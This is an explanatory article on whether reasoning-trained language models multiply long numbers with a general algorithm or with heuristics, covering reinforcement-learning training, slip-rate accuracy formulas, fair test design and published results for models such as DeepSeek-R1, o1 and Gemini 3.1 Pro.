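# How reasoning models multiply long numbers: a general algorithm or heuristics applied step by step?

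## What is being tested, and why use multiplication?

A large language model is a neural network that developers train on an enormous collection of documents to predict what text comes next. For a long time, these models were poor at multiplying anything beyond small numbers. In September 2024 OpenAI released an early version of o1, which it had trained to write out a long stretch of reasoning before answering. Yuntian Deng, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, reported in AIhub's *Why ChatGPT struggles with math* (2024) that the older GPT-4o struggled even with four-digit multiplication, while o1 struggled beyond nine digits. Newer models can multiply longer numbers, but Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026) found in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* that accuracy still falls as the numbers grow, across several model families.

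Accuracy could fall on longer numbers for two quite different reasons. The model may follow a single general procedure, as a careful pupil does with long multiplication, and occasionally write a wrong digit. Or it may have no single procedure and instead combine shortcuts that don't cover every case, so it fails when longer numbers include cases the shortcuts miss. Both explanations predict right answers on short numbers and more wrong ones on long numbers, so we can't tell from the decline alone which is correct.

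### How a reasoning model arrives at a product

A language model handles text as tokens, which are short strings such as a word, part of a word or a few digits. One run of the network, called a forward pass, produces one token. The software adds that token to the text and runs the network again. Every pass uses the same number of layers, however hard the question is.

Multiplication is awkward for a model that has to answer with no working. To give 347 × 86, it must start with the leftmost digits of 29,842, which depend on carries from the right, so the whole calculation has to fit into the handful of passes that produce the answer. A reasoning-trained model first writes a trace, the reasoning text that comes before its final answer. Once the trace contains "347 × 6 = 2,082", later passes can read the 2,082 instead of recalculating it.

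Reinforcement learning is what teaches a model to write useful traces. The developer lets the model attempt a question many times, checks the final answers and makes the successful attempts more likely. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, published its recipe in some detail. For each question its experimental model R1-Zero produced 16 attempts. A program compared each final answer with the known one and gave a reward for a match, with a further reward for putting the reasoning between the prescribed markers. Each attempt then received a score, called its advantage:

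advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

Suppose 4 of 16 attempts at 347 × 86 end in the right answer, 29,842, and all 16 keep to the format. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right attempt then gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the network slightly more likely to produce the tokens in the right attempts and slightly less likely to produce those in the wrong ones. If all 16 attempts are right, or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about arithmetic from the question.

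The reward depends on the final answer and the format, and DeepSeek-AI deliberately put no other constraint on the reasoning. A trace that reaches 29,842 by the school method gets the same reward as one that reaches it by a lucky shortcut or by two errors that cancel. This kind of training therefore doesn't directly favour a general procedure, although a general procedure will presumably win more rewards over many problems. A model could also learn a method from sources other than reinforcement learning. The school procedure appears in ordinary training text, and *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) reports that the released model, DeepSeek-R1, also learned from example traces, some of which human annotators had corrected.

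### Three ways to multiply 347 by 86

Balter and colleagues distinguish three methods, all familiar from human arithmetic.

The first is column multiplication. Take the 6 of 86 and multiply it through 347 from the right: 7 × 6 = 42, write 2 and carry 4; 4 × 6 = 24, plus 4 is 28, write 8 and carry 2; 3 × 6 = 18, plus 2 is 20. That gives 2,082. The same routine with the 8 gives 2,776, which moves one place to the left because the 8 stands for 80, so it counts as 27,760. The sum is

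2,082 + 27,760 = 29,842.

The numbers 2,082 and 27,760 are partial products: one operand multiplied by a single digit or place-value part of the other. ("Operands" are simply the two numbers to be multiplied.)

Distributive decomposition splits an operand into convenient parts, multiplies each part and adds the results. Splitting 347 into 300 + 40 + 7 gives

25,800 + 3,440 + 602 = 29,842.

Rounding and compensation replaces an operand with a nearby round number and then corrects the difference. Since 347 is 3 short of 350, one can calculate 350 × 86 = 30,100 and take away 3 × 86 = 258:

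30,100 − 258 = 29,842.

The first two methods are algorithms, meaning fixed procedures that give the right product for operands of any length if every step is carried out correctly. A heuristic is a shortcut that gives a right or nearly right result for some operands and fails for others. (Balter and colleagues use "heuristic" more loosely, for all three methods.) Rounding and compensation is a borderline case. It is algebraically exact for any numbers, but it saves work only for some of them. Rounding 5,273 to 5,000, for example, leaves a correction of 273 × 86, which is another long multiplication. A model that leaves out the correction, or gets it wrong whenever it is large, is using a heuristic.

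Other heuristics are simpler. For example, the product of 347 and 86 must end in 2, because 7 × 6 = 42, and it must be near 30,000. Neither fact gives the answer, but when the numbers are small, enough such hints together can rule out every other candidate. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) argues that several language models solve short arithmetic problems this way inside a single forward pass, using a "bag of heuristics".

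In principle, training could merge a model's many heuristics into one procedure that works for operands of any length. This merging is called consolidation. A model that had consolidated its arithmetic would use the same procedure for 15-digit numbers as for 10-digit ones.

### The text and the steps beneath it

A reasoning model can follow an algorithm in its written trace while using heuristics to produce each step. The trace may set out column multiplication perfectly, but it doesn't show how the model's forward passes produce each number. The line "347 × 6 = 2,082" can be a correct step of the algorithm even if the network found 2,082 by combining clues about its size and its last digit.

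A model can write out a correct plan for a multiplication and still fail to carry out one of the steps. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) describes a very small network, with about 10.6 million parameters, that learned from examples to write its working. For 983 × 43 it wrote the correct split, (900 + 80 + 3) × (40 + 3), and in the traces the researchers inspected, its failures did not come from single-digit products or trailing zeros. It usually failed on the last line, where the format required it to add as many as nine numbers at once with no running total. It scored 0.0% on multi-digit multiplication. The researchers attributed this to the network having only six layers, too few for such a sum in a single pass. Neither the plan nor the score alone would show that the model had set out the problem correctly but usually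 failed at the final addition. It is not a reasoning-trained model, and its failure is far cruder than theirs, but whether the written method is sound and whether each step is reliable are separate questions for the large models too.

### Why multiplication

Deng argues that multiplication tests whether a model has learned a principle or memorised cases. A student who can multiply nine-digit numbers can handle ten digits without a new lesson, whereas a model that has only absorbed examples up to nine digits typically can't. This is a good reason to use multiplication, but lower accuracy on longer numbers doesn't rule out a general algorithm. A 10×10 problem (two ten-digit numbers) involves 100 single-digit products, compared with 81 for 9×9, so there are more chances to slip. If a model follows an algorithm with occasional slips, its accuracy should also fall, at a rate given by a simple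 formula.

Multiplication is unusual among tests of language models because memorisation is easy to rule out. There are only 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, so the whole table could have appeared in training text. There are about 8 × 10¹⁹ pairs of ten-digit numbers, and a randomly drawn one has almost certainly never appeared anywhere. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) points out that fixed collections of problems lose their value once the best models solve nearly all of them. A generator that draws new numbers can make the problems harder by adding digits. Answers are also easy to check, since any computer can calculate the exact product.

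If a model fails to prove a theorem, it may have lacked an idea or some background knowledge, and it is hard to tell which. Neither is a likely reason for failing at long multiplication, because the method is taught in primary school and current models can recite it on request.

The work also grows faster in multiplication than in addition. Adding two n-digit numbers takes n column additions. Multiplying them by the column method takes n² digit products, because every digit of one operand is multiplied by every digit of the other. That is 9 products for 3×3, 100 for 10×10 and 400 for 20×20. Doubling the operand length (the number of digits in each number) quadruples the work, while the procedure stays the same. Digits of the answer can also depend on operand digits that are far apart. In 347 × 86, the tens digit of the answer depends on 4 × 6, 7 × 8 and the carry from 7 × 6. In a 10×10 problem,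 the column with the most terms adds ten digit products plus a carry.

Operand length alone can be a misleading measure of difficulty because zeros add little work. For example, 4,000 × 7,000 has two four-digit operands but requires only one product of nonzero digits. Balter and colleagues therefore measure difficulty by arithmetic load, C, which is the total number of digits in both operands times the number of those digits that are not zero. For 347 × 86, C is 5 × 5 = 25. For two n-digit numbers without zeros, it is 2n × 2n = 4n². They acknowledge that the measure is rough because it ignores carries, but it correctly ranks 4,000 × 7,000 (C = 16) well below 4,738 × 2,951 (C = 64).

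### What makes a test fair

The model must not have a calculator or be able to run code. With an external tool, it gets the answer "without the network performing the reasoning itself" (*Large Language Models and Algorithm Execution*, 2026), and the score measures whether it can copy two numbers into the tool. Using a tool is the sensible way to multiply in practical work, but it doesn't show whether the model itself uses a general algorithm or heuristics.

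The operands should be random, because hand-picked numbers tend to suit one method better than another. For example, 49 × 51 is 50² − 1, and 47 × 60 is 47 × 6 with a zero added at the end. Balter and colleagues use such pairs on purpose, to see which method a model tends to choose, but a test set made up of them would provide little evidence about how models multiply in general.

Answers should be scored by exact match, so that a 20-digit product with even one wrong digit counts as wrong. This strict standard is needed to distinguish an algorithm from an estimate. For example, rounding 347 to 350 in 347 × 86 and forgetting the correction gives 30,100, which is within 1% of the true product and would score well if partial credit were given for close answers.

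Testing long multiplication requires a generous token limit. If writing each digit product with its carry takes ten tokens, multiplying two 20-digit numbers takes 4,000 tokens before the additions or any checking. OpenAI's guide to its reasoning models advises developers who are starting out to reserve at least 25,000 tokens, and warns that a response can hit its limit before any visible text appears. A scoring script that doesn't check for this will mark the product wrong, even though the model may have made no arithmetic errors. Token use also varies widely between models. In Balter and colleagues' comparison, Gemini 3.1 Pro used at least ten times as many output tokens as the others.

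Testers also have to know and report whether reasoning was switched on, which often isn't clear from the model's name. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4*, the default reasoning effort for both GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 is "none". Anyone who called either model without changing that setting tested it with no hidden reasoning, though it may still have written some steps in its visible answer. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Thinking*, Claude Opus 4.8 reasons only if the request asks for it, while Claude Opus 5.5 offers no way to turn reasoning off. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also rejects the "none" setting. Outside researchers therefore can't compare how Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra performs with and without a reasoning trace.

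Even a perfectly run test may not reveal which method the model used, because many companies don't show the full reasoning trace. When OpenAI introduced o1, it showed users a summary instead of the raw trace. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) lists user experience, competitive advantage and the wish to keep the trace unaltered for safety monitoring among the reasons. Anthropic's interface returns either a summary written by a different model or no reasoning text, and Google also provides summaries of Gemini's reasoning. A summary might mention that the model split one operand into parts but omit the line where it dropped a carry. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models expose the full text, so the detailed evidence on method comes largely from open models. For many of the strongest commercial models, researchers have only the final answers, the token counts and any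 summaries.

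## What accuracy would an algorithm predict, and what would heuristics predict?

For models whose reasoning traces we can't see, the main evidence about how they multiply is their accuracy at each operand length. To interpret it, we first need to know how accuracy would change with length if a model followed a general algorithm and occasionally made a mistake.

### Accuracy with a constant slip rate

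Besides its n² digit products, column multiplication of two n-digit numbers needs roughly as many single-digit additions to sum the partial products. The total number of elementary operations is therefore

N ≈ 2n².

Suppose each operation goes wrong with the same probability p, the slip rate. Suppose also that slips are independent, so that one slip makes another neither more nor less likely, and that a single slip ruins the product. The answer is then right only if all N operations are right, which happens with probability

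accuracy = (1 − p)^N ≈ (1 − p)^(2n²).

Balter and colleagues use this error model for multiplication, and *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) proves it for any task with N independent steps. For operands without zeros, the exponent is half the arithmetic load C.

| Problem | Operations (N) | Accuracy if p = 0.001 | Accuracy if p = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5×5 | 50 | 95% | 99.5% |
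| 10×10 | 200 | 82% | 98% |
| 20×20 | 800 | 45% | 92% |
| 30×30 | 1,800 | 17% | 84% |

A model that gets 999 operations in 1,000 right would fail about five out of six 30×30 problems, even though it always follows the correct method.

Setting the accuracy to one half and solving for n gives the length at which the model gets half its products right:

half-accuracy length = √(ln 2 / 2p).

For p = 0.001 this is about 18.6 digits, and for p = 0.0001 it is about 59. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) points out that small gains in step accuracy make much longer tasks possible for a model that is already fairly reliable. This is true of multiplication if we count operations, since a tenfold lower slip rate allows ten times as many. But the number of operations grows with the square of the number of digits, so the number of digits grows only by a factor of √10, or about 3.2.

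### Comparing two lengths

In practice nobody outside the company knows p, and the 2 in 2n² is a rough guess. One model might write out every carry, while another works in blocks of three digits and needs far fewer operations. Both unknowns disappear if we compare the same model at two lengths. Making the operands k times longer multiplies the number of operations by k², so

accuracy at kn digits = (accuracy at n digits)^(k²).

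A model that scores 95% at some length should therefore score about 81% at twice that length (0.95⁴), 63% at three times and 44% at four times.

The exponent depends on how fast the work grows. When adding two numbers, the work is proportional to the number of digits, so doubling the length only squares the accuracy, and 95% becomes 90%. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) applies the same idea to puzzles. In the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of disks between pegs, N disks take 2^N − 1 moves. At the paper's illustrative slip rate of 5% per move, the formula gives an accuracy of 46% for four disks and about 0.1% for seven. The slip rate is the same throughout, even though the drop looks like a sudden collapse in ability.

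The useful evidence is therefore how steeply accuracy falls as the numbers get longer. A model that scores 95% on 10×10 and 80% on 20×20 is behaving like a reliable procedure with rare slips. If it scores 95% and then 10%, independent slips at a constant rate can't be the whole explanation. Published accuracies at several lengths make this check possible, although small samples make it imprecise. A model that gets 95 out of 100 problems right could plausibly have a true accuracy anywhere from 89% to 98%. With independent slips at a constant rate, its expected accuracy at twice the length could then be anywhere from about 62% to 92%.

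### Corrections and clusters of slips

Reasoning-trained models often check their work. If a model catches and repairs a share d of its slips, the effective slip rate falls from p to p(1 − d). Catching 90% of slips has the same effect as making a tenth as many, so it also increases the half-accuracy length about 3.2 times. The k² rule still holds if d is the same at every length. If the model checks long calculations less thoroughly than short ones, d falls with length and accuracy drops faster than the rule predicts.

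Yann LeCun, a critic of language models, has used the same kind of formula to argue that long outputs almost inevitably go wrong. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026) accepts the algebra but questions whether errors are independent and impossible to recover from in trained systems with a checker. This objection is important because the formula depends heavily on both assumptions.

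*Odds Law* (2026) gives limits on accuracy that hold even if errors at different steps aren't independent. Accuracy is at least 1 minus the sum of the error rates of all the steps, and at most the reliability of the weakest step. For p = 0.001, accuracy must be between 80% and 99.9% on 10×10 and between 20% and 99.9% on 20×20. We can therefore predict little about long problems from the average slip rate unless we also know how the slips are spread across traces.

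Two papers disagree about whether clustered errors raise or lower accuracy. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) measured errors in tasks where a model must track a changing state, and found an error rate of 3.1% after a correct step and 8.9% after a wrong one. It notes that such correlations would raise the chance of an error-free run, whereas *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* argues that they can only lower the success rate.

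Whether clustering changes the share of error-free traces depends on which error rate we hold fixed. Those two figures imply an average error rate of about 3.3%. If errors were independent at that rate, 19% of 50-step traces would be error-free. With clustering, the share is 21%, because more of the errors fall in traces that have already failed. If we instead hold fixed the 3.1% rate after a correct step, the higher rate after an error doesn't change the number of error-free traces. It does affect accuracy if the model can repair its mistakes, since there are then more to repair. An error rate that rises as the trace gets longer, even before any mistake, would make accuracy fall faster than under the k² rule. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* reports that step accuracy does not stay constant over long tasks.

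A constant success rate per step describes some behaviour reasonably well. In *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026), one model questions another to identify one of N abstracts, with one more round for each doubling of N. Pooled over five models, the win rate fell from 95% at N = 4 to 55% at N = 1,024, which the paper explains by a reliability of about 0.93 per round. But its fitted curve starts at 101%, and a product of probabilities cannot exceed 100%. The regression evidently fitted the starting level as well as the rate, so the claim that a single parameter reproduces the results is too strong.

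### *Faith and Fate*

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) is an important source of the view that language models multiply by matching familiar patterns. It represents each problem as a computation graph, a diagram in which every intermediate result is a point and arrows show which results feed into which. For 7 × 49, the 7 and the 9 feed into 63, which splits into a written 3 and a carry of 6. The 7 and the 4 feed into 28, adding the carry makes 34, and putting 34 in front of the 3 gives 343. The longest chain of arrows measures how many steps the model has to perform in sequence.

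Without any examples in the prompt, ChatGPT scored 55% on 3×3 problems and GPT-4 scored 59%. Accuracy fell to near zero on the larger problems, which had at most five digits per operand. (From 59% at three digits, the k² rule would give 23% at five.)

Dziri and colleagues then trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems, covering nearly every pair of operands within certain sizes, with no operand longer than four digits. The model was almost perfect on new problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones. It still failed on larger ones when it was trained to write out its working, or when training continued long after its accuracy had levelled off.

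They concluded that the models recognised pieces of the computation graph they had seen in training and combined them, rather than learning the procedure. Three findings support this. Sub-calculations in correctly answered problems appeared more often in the training data than those in wrongly answered ones. The models picked up simple regularities, such as the last digit of the product depending only on the last digits of the operands. On 4×2 problems, a size absent from training, 82.3% of the correct final answers came with at least one error in the working.

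The last finding is the strongest evidence, because a model that reaches the right product despite errors in its working probably didn't get the product from that working. The evidence on familiar sub-calculations is weaker because it is a correlation, and the researchers had no access to the models' internal activations.

Their theoretical argument is that errors compound. Suppose a model adds partial products perfectly but calculates each one incorrectly with probability ε, independently of the others. The chance that all n partial products are right is (1 − ε)^n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. The small chance that wrong partial products still add up to the right total also shrinks towards zero.

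This is a version of the slip formula, and it applies equally to a model that follows the school method with occasional slips. Dziri and colleagues acknowledge that their results apply to "any high-performant estimator of reasoning tasks". Any model with a fixed, independent error rate will eventually fail at long multiplication, whether or not it matches patterns, so the case for pattern matching has to rest on the experiments.

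"Faith and Fate" also shows how recovery from errors would affect accuracy. If a correct calculation goes wrong with probability ε at each step, and a wrong one returns to the correct path with probability at most c, then accuracy approaches a limit of at most c/(c + ε) as problems get longer. The paper argues that c is tiny because a wrong input would produce the right output only by luck. With ε = 0.001 and c = 0.0001, the limit is about 9%. But a model that rechecks its working can recover deliberately. If that raises c to 0.05, the limit rises to about 98%, and compounding errors no longer guarantee that accuracy will collapse.

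The main objection to applying *Faith and Fate* to current systems is that the models it tested, GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4, all predate o1 and were not trained to reason. GPT-3's extra training had it imitate fixed examples and did not reward it for finding a method that worked or noticing a mistake. The results are good evidence about those models, but they don't show whether reinforcement learning produces something different.

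### A steep fall while following the right method

In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) challenge the pattern-matching account with a different explanation of errors in long calculations. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, all with reasoning switched on. A constant, independent slip rate didn't fit the data well, but they didn't conclude that the models lacked an algorithm.

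Their explanation involves attention, the mechanism by which a network draws on earlier tokens when producing the next one. At each step of a long multiplication, only a few digits matter. If the network gives slight weight to the irrelevant ones as well, a longer problem adds more noise. The model writes a wrong token once the noise is large enough to cross a threshold. In simplified form,

accuracy = probability that E₁² + … + E_q² < τ²,

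where each E is a random error whose typical size grows in proportion to the length c, q is the number of directions in which the output can plausibly go wrong, and τ is the threshold. The resulting curve stays near 100% for short problems and then drops quickly. The errors are correlated because the same imperfect attention settings apply throughout the calculation.

In Raju and Netrapalli's multiplication test, one operand was always 7869 and the other had c digits, so the work grew in proportion to c. If the chance of a slip at each step were constant, doubling c would lower accuracy from 95% to about 90%. With the values of q that they fitted, their formula instead predicts a drop from 95% to about 47% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 28% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 24% for DeepSeek-R1. The prompt spelled out the column method, so the models didn't have to come up with a method themselves. If their account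 is right, accuracy can fall much faster than a constant slip rate would predict, even when a model follows a general algorithm.

The fit alone doesn't establish the mechanism. The researchers looked at final answers rather than at attention inside the networks, and a different assumption about how the noise grows fits about equally well. A set of heuristics that works on short numbers and fails on long ones could also produce a plateau followed by a steep drop.

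Raju and Netrapalli found that Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors on plain addition were erratic and did not fit the formula at all. When a new prompt made the model add digit by digit in a prescribed way, the formula fitted again. They suggest that the model had been using different methods for different lengths.

They also tried to reduce the noise by prompting Gemini 2.5 Flash to convert each number into a polynomial, which labels every digit with its place: 347 becomes 3x² + 4x + 7. Flash then multiplied more accurately than Gemini 2.5 Pro did with the ordinary prompt. We would expect this if Flash had been mixing up the digits' places. However, the new method also postpones all carrying until the end, and the prompt included an instruction to check the digits carefully, so the labels may not be the only reason for the higher accuracy.

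### Running out of room, or abandoning the procedure

A model may also know the procedure but run out of tokens before finishing it. If each of the 2n² operations takes ten tokens, the trace needs 20n² tokens. A limit of 25,000 tokens is then enough to multiply two 35-digit numbers but not two 36-digit numbers. A model with a slip rate of 0.0001 per operation would score about 78% at 35 digits and 0% at 36. If it also checked the whole calculation once, it could only finish multiplications of numbers with up to 25 digits.

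The model may also stop following the procedure before it reaches any limit, for example by skipping lines or switching to an estimate. Token counts can help reveal this even when the trace is hidden. A model that writes out the full column method should use about four times as many tokens when the operands double in length. If its token use levels off while the operands keep growing, it probably isn't writing out every step.

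### What would tell the explanations apart?

| | Algorithm with constant slips | Heuristics | Running out of tokens or abandoning the procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape of the curve | Smooth fall that obeys the k² rule | High while the shortcuts cover the cases, then a steep or uneven fall | Follows the slip formula up to some length, then drops abruptly |
| First error in the trace | Equally likely at each operation | Concentrated in the kinds of step that the shortcuts handle badly | Late in the trace, or absent if the trace simply stops |
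| Round or familiar operands | Help only where zeros reduce the work | Help even when the amount of work is the same | Help if they shorten the trace |
| Tokenisation (how the software splits numbers into tokens) | Little effect once the trace writes digits separately | Accuracy changes with the way digits are grouped | Matters mainly through the number of tokens used |
| Beyond the lengths seen in training | No sudden change | Sharp fall | A sudden change only where the trace is cut short or the method changes |

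If the chance of a slip is the same at every step, more first errors will fall in the first half of a trace than in the second, because a trace that has already gone wrong can't have its first error later. In a 20×20 problem with a slip probability of p = 0.001 per step, about 60% of first errors fall in the first half. The fair measure is the number of first errors at a given step divided by the number of traces that were still correct when they reached it. If that rate is much higher for some kinds of operation, such as those with carries, the slips aren't uniform.

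Errors in the middle digits of the product are also poor evidence that a model uses heuristics. Dziri and colleagues found that heuristics often get the first and last digits right, but a model that makes slips while following an algorithm will also make more mistakes in the middle. The middle columns have the most digit products to add, whereas the last column has only one.

A test for sensitivity to round numbers should compare problems that require the same amount of column work. For example, 4,998 × 6,997 and 4,738 × 2,951 both require 16 single-digit multiplications and contain no zeros. The first is much easier to solve by rounding to 5,000 × 7,000 and correcting for the difference, so higher accuracy on problems like it would suggest that the model uses that shortcut. The model could still have a general algorithm that it uses when the shortcut doesn't help.

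Tokenisation can also produce misleading patterns. A model that works in three-digit blocks needs an extra block when the operands grow from nine digits to ten, but not from ten to eleven, so its accuracy could fall in steps even if it follows a general algorithm. Comparing lengths that are multiples of three, such as 6, 12 and 24, removes this effect, and the k² rule still applies.

Accuracy on numbers longer than those in the training data would be the clearest test, but it requires knowing the trained lengths. Dziri and colleagues knew which problems they had used to fine-tune GPT-3, so they could say exactly where its training ended. Companies rarely publish that information for commercial reasoning models. Without it, a sharp fall in accuracy at 15 digits might mark either the edge of the training data or the length at which attention noise crosses its threshold.

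## How many digits can reasoning models multiply?

The better-documented tests suggest that leading reasoning-trained models multiply six-digit numbers reliably and mostly fail by about 15 digits. The length at which accuracy starts to fall depends on the model, the token limit, the choice of problems and whether the tester switched reasoning on. Several testers don't report whether reasoning was on, so some published figures may describe models that weren't reasoning.

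### Tests from 2024 and 2025

The earliest comparison is Deng's, which put the limit at four digits for GPT-4o and nine for o1. His interview for the University of Waterloo's *Q&A with the Experts* (2024) gives no percentages or sample sizes, so we can't tell whether o1's accuracy at ten digits was 80% or 20%. We would need to know that to distinguish occasional slips from a missing procedure.

Marjanović and colleagues ran a much better documented test on DeepSeek-R1. They drew 40 pairs of numbers at each length and had R1 multiply each pair six times, for 240 traces per length, with a limit of 32,000 tokens per trace. R1 was always right up to 6×6 digits and almost always wrong above 12×12. From 7×7 to 11×11, its results were mixed and varied with trace length. The researchers describe these three bands and plot accuracy against trace length, so they don't give a single percentage for each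 operand length.

In May 2025 the blogger S. Anand gave 50 models one attempt at each of seven products, from 12 × 12 up to 987,654,321 × 123,456,789, and published the results as *are llms any good at mental math*. Only five entries got the seven-digit product right, all OpenAI reasoning models: o1-mini, o3, o3-mini at its high setting (it failed at its ordinary setting), and o4-mini at two settings. Reasoning made less difference in models from other companies. Gemini 2.5 Flash got the same four products right with thinking on or off, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on also got no further than 12,345 × 6,789.

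No model got credit for the nine-digit product in May 2025, but the answer key was wrong. The correct answer is 121,932,631,112,635,269. Anand explained in June 2026, when he updated his results page, *LLM Mental Math*, that the program had rounded the expected value because JavaScript's standard numbers can't hold those 18 digits exactly. If the program required an exact match, a model that gave the right answer would have failed. The score of zero isn't good evidence that no model could do it.

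A month later, *Replicating "The Illusion of Thinking" Paper with Simple Arithmetic* (Dalton, 2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on numbers of various lengths, with several caps on reasoning tokens at each length. Accuracy fell abruptly as the numbers grew. With a higher cap, the drop came at longer numbers, but the curve kept much the same shape. Past a certain length, the model also wrote fewer tokens than it had on easier problems, even though it had not reached the cap. With a cap of 4,096 tokens, it never used more than about 3,000.

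Dalton concludes that the model relies on heuristics that fail on long problems. The falling token counts suggest that it stopped writing out every step, but it might still be able to carry out the full procedure. The post gives its results only as a chart and doesn't include the number of problems tested at each length, so we can't compare the steepness of the fall with the k² rule.

### Why did DeepSeek-R1 fail at five digits?

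In *Mathematical Computation and Reasoning Errors by Large Language Models* (Zhang and Graf, 2025), R1 got only 4 of 30 answers right on 5×5 problems, whereas Marjanović and colleagues had found it always right at this length. Zhang and Graf gave four models ten problems and ran the set three times. OpenAI's o1 got all 30 right, and GPT-4o got 2. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base model as R1 but isn't primarily a reasoning model, got 28.

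The two set-ups must have differed in some way, because the gap is too large to be chance. Even if R1's true accuracy at 5×5 were only 50%, it would score 4 or fewer out of 30 about three times in 100,000, assuming independent attempts.

Zhang and Graf attribute R1's errors to "overthinking", saying it kept reconsidering its intermediate steps and lost track of what it needed for the answer. That may describe the outputs they saw, but it doesn't explain why R1 did so well elsewhere. Marjanović and colleagues sorted their traces by length and found that R1 was right on products up to 6×6 however long it reasoned, so long deliberation alone evidently doesn't make it fail on numbers of this size.

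A low token limit is a more plausible cause. It would cut R1 off while it was still checking, so the output would look like endless reflection with no correct answer at the end. It would also fit R1's other scores. In the same study, R1 solved all 30 word problems that asked for a pair of two-digit numbers with a given sum and product, and those probably need much less writing. The interface could also be the cause, for instance if it returned the trace and the answer separately and the researchers' program read the wrong one. Zhang and Graf don't give their prompt, interface or token limit, so both explanations are guesses.

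R1 also did badly in Anand's test, where it got 12 × 12 and 123 × 456 right but failed every longer product, while DeepSeek-V3 got five of the seven right. Because two separate testers found R1 far behind V3, a one-off mistake by Zhang and Graf is less likely, but similar restrictions on R1's output could still explain both low scores.

The result from Marjanović and colleagues deserves more weight because they used 240 traces per length and reported their token limit. A poor set-up can also easily make a capable model fail, but it is hard to see how a set-up without a calculator could make an incapable model multiply six-digit numbers correctly every time. The low scores mainly show how much can go wrong when someone tests a reasoning model through an interface with unknown settings.

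### How much depends on reasoning

In *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025) tested eight leading models, some with extensive reasoning and some with little or none. The nine numerical tasks used numbers with up to 15 significant digits, including decimals. Both groups did very well at addition. On multiplication, the models with little or no reasoning did very poorly, and none scored above 60% on a measure that roughly counts how many leading digits are right before the first error. Performance improved only when models wrote long traces, which took between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens for a single calculation. The researchers told the models not to use calculators but couldn't check whether the commercial ones complied, so they treat those models' scores as upper bounds.

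A model that writes no working has to do the whole calculation in the forward passes that produce the answer, and even three-digit numbers can be too long for it. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, gave five small models bare prompts of the form "x × y =" and stopped each answer after ten tokens. Gemma 4 E2B got 40% of two-digit by two-digit (2×2) problems right, 2.6% of 3×3 and 0.8% of 3×4. Qwen3.5-2B got 26.5% of the 3×3 problems right. These models are far smaller than the commercial ones, so comparing the two groups doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

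### Balter and colleagues' curves

Balter and colleagues published the most detailed figures of 2026. They generated 10,000 multiplication problems with varying numbers of digits and zeros, and presented each as text, as an image and, where possible, as audio. For each model and format they then fitted a curve that gives the probability of a correct answer at any arithmetic load C:

probability correct = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁C)).

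Here b₀ sets how well the model does on the easiest problems, and b₁, which is negative, sets how quickly accuracy falls as the load grows. The model gets half its answers right at a load of −b₀/b₁. For GPT-5.4 with ordinary numerals, b₀ is 11.08 and b₁ is −0.1614, so that load is about 69. Two n-digit numbers without zeros have a load of 4n², so GPT-5.4's accuracy falls to 50% at slightly more than four digits.

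The other models with fitted curves are surprisingly close. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-VL-30B reach 50% at loads of 51 to 53, or about 3.6 digits. xAI's Grok 4.20 reaches it at 70 and Qwen3-VL-235B at 74, or 4.2 to 4.3 digits. GPT-4o's figure agrees well with Deng's finding that the model struggled at four digits.

Balter and colleagues don't say which reasoning settings they used for GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 or the Gemini models. Most likely they left GPT-5.4 on its default, which uses no hidden reasoning unless the developer asks for it. It managed only four digits, which would be odd for a 2026 model with reasoning switched on, since o1 managed about nine in 2024. GPT-5.4 also did slightly worse than Qwen3-VL-235B, which the researchers ran in its "Instruct" version, a type meant to answer without long reasoning. If GPT-5.4 did run without hidden reasoning, its score shouldn't count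 as a limit on reasoning models.

Gemini 3.1 Pro made no mistakes at any load up to 100, the original maximum, but it took over an hour per format where the other models took minutes, and it used at least ten times as many tokens. This strongly suggests that it was reasoning at length. The researchers extended the range to 400 and found that its accuracy began to fall at a load of about 360. Their example is 1,632,178,320 × 5,683,473,970. Both numbers end in zero, so this ten-digit problem is really a nine-digit multiplication with two zeros added to the result. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy therefore began to fall at around nine or ten digits, near the length at which Deng reported trouble for o1. But "struggles" and "began to degrade" are loose descriptions, so the two models could have had very different accuracies at that length.

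### Other results from 2026

*Beyond Accuracy* tests longer numbers, at six lengths between 1 and 15 digits. It reports that the leading models stay above 50% accuracy through eight-digit multiplication, smaller models collapse at four digits, and all fail at 15. These results are for groups of models, so we can't tie them to a particular model or reasoning setting.

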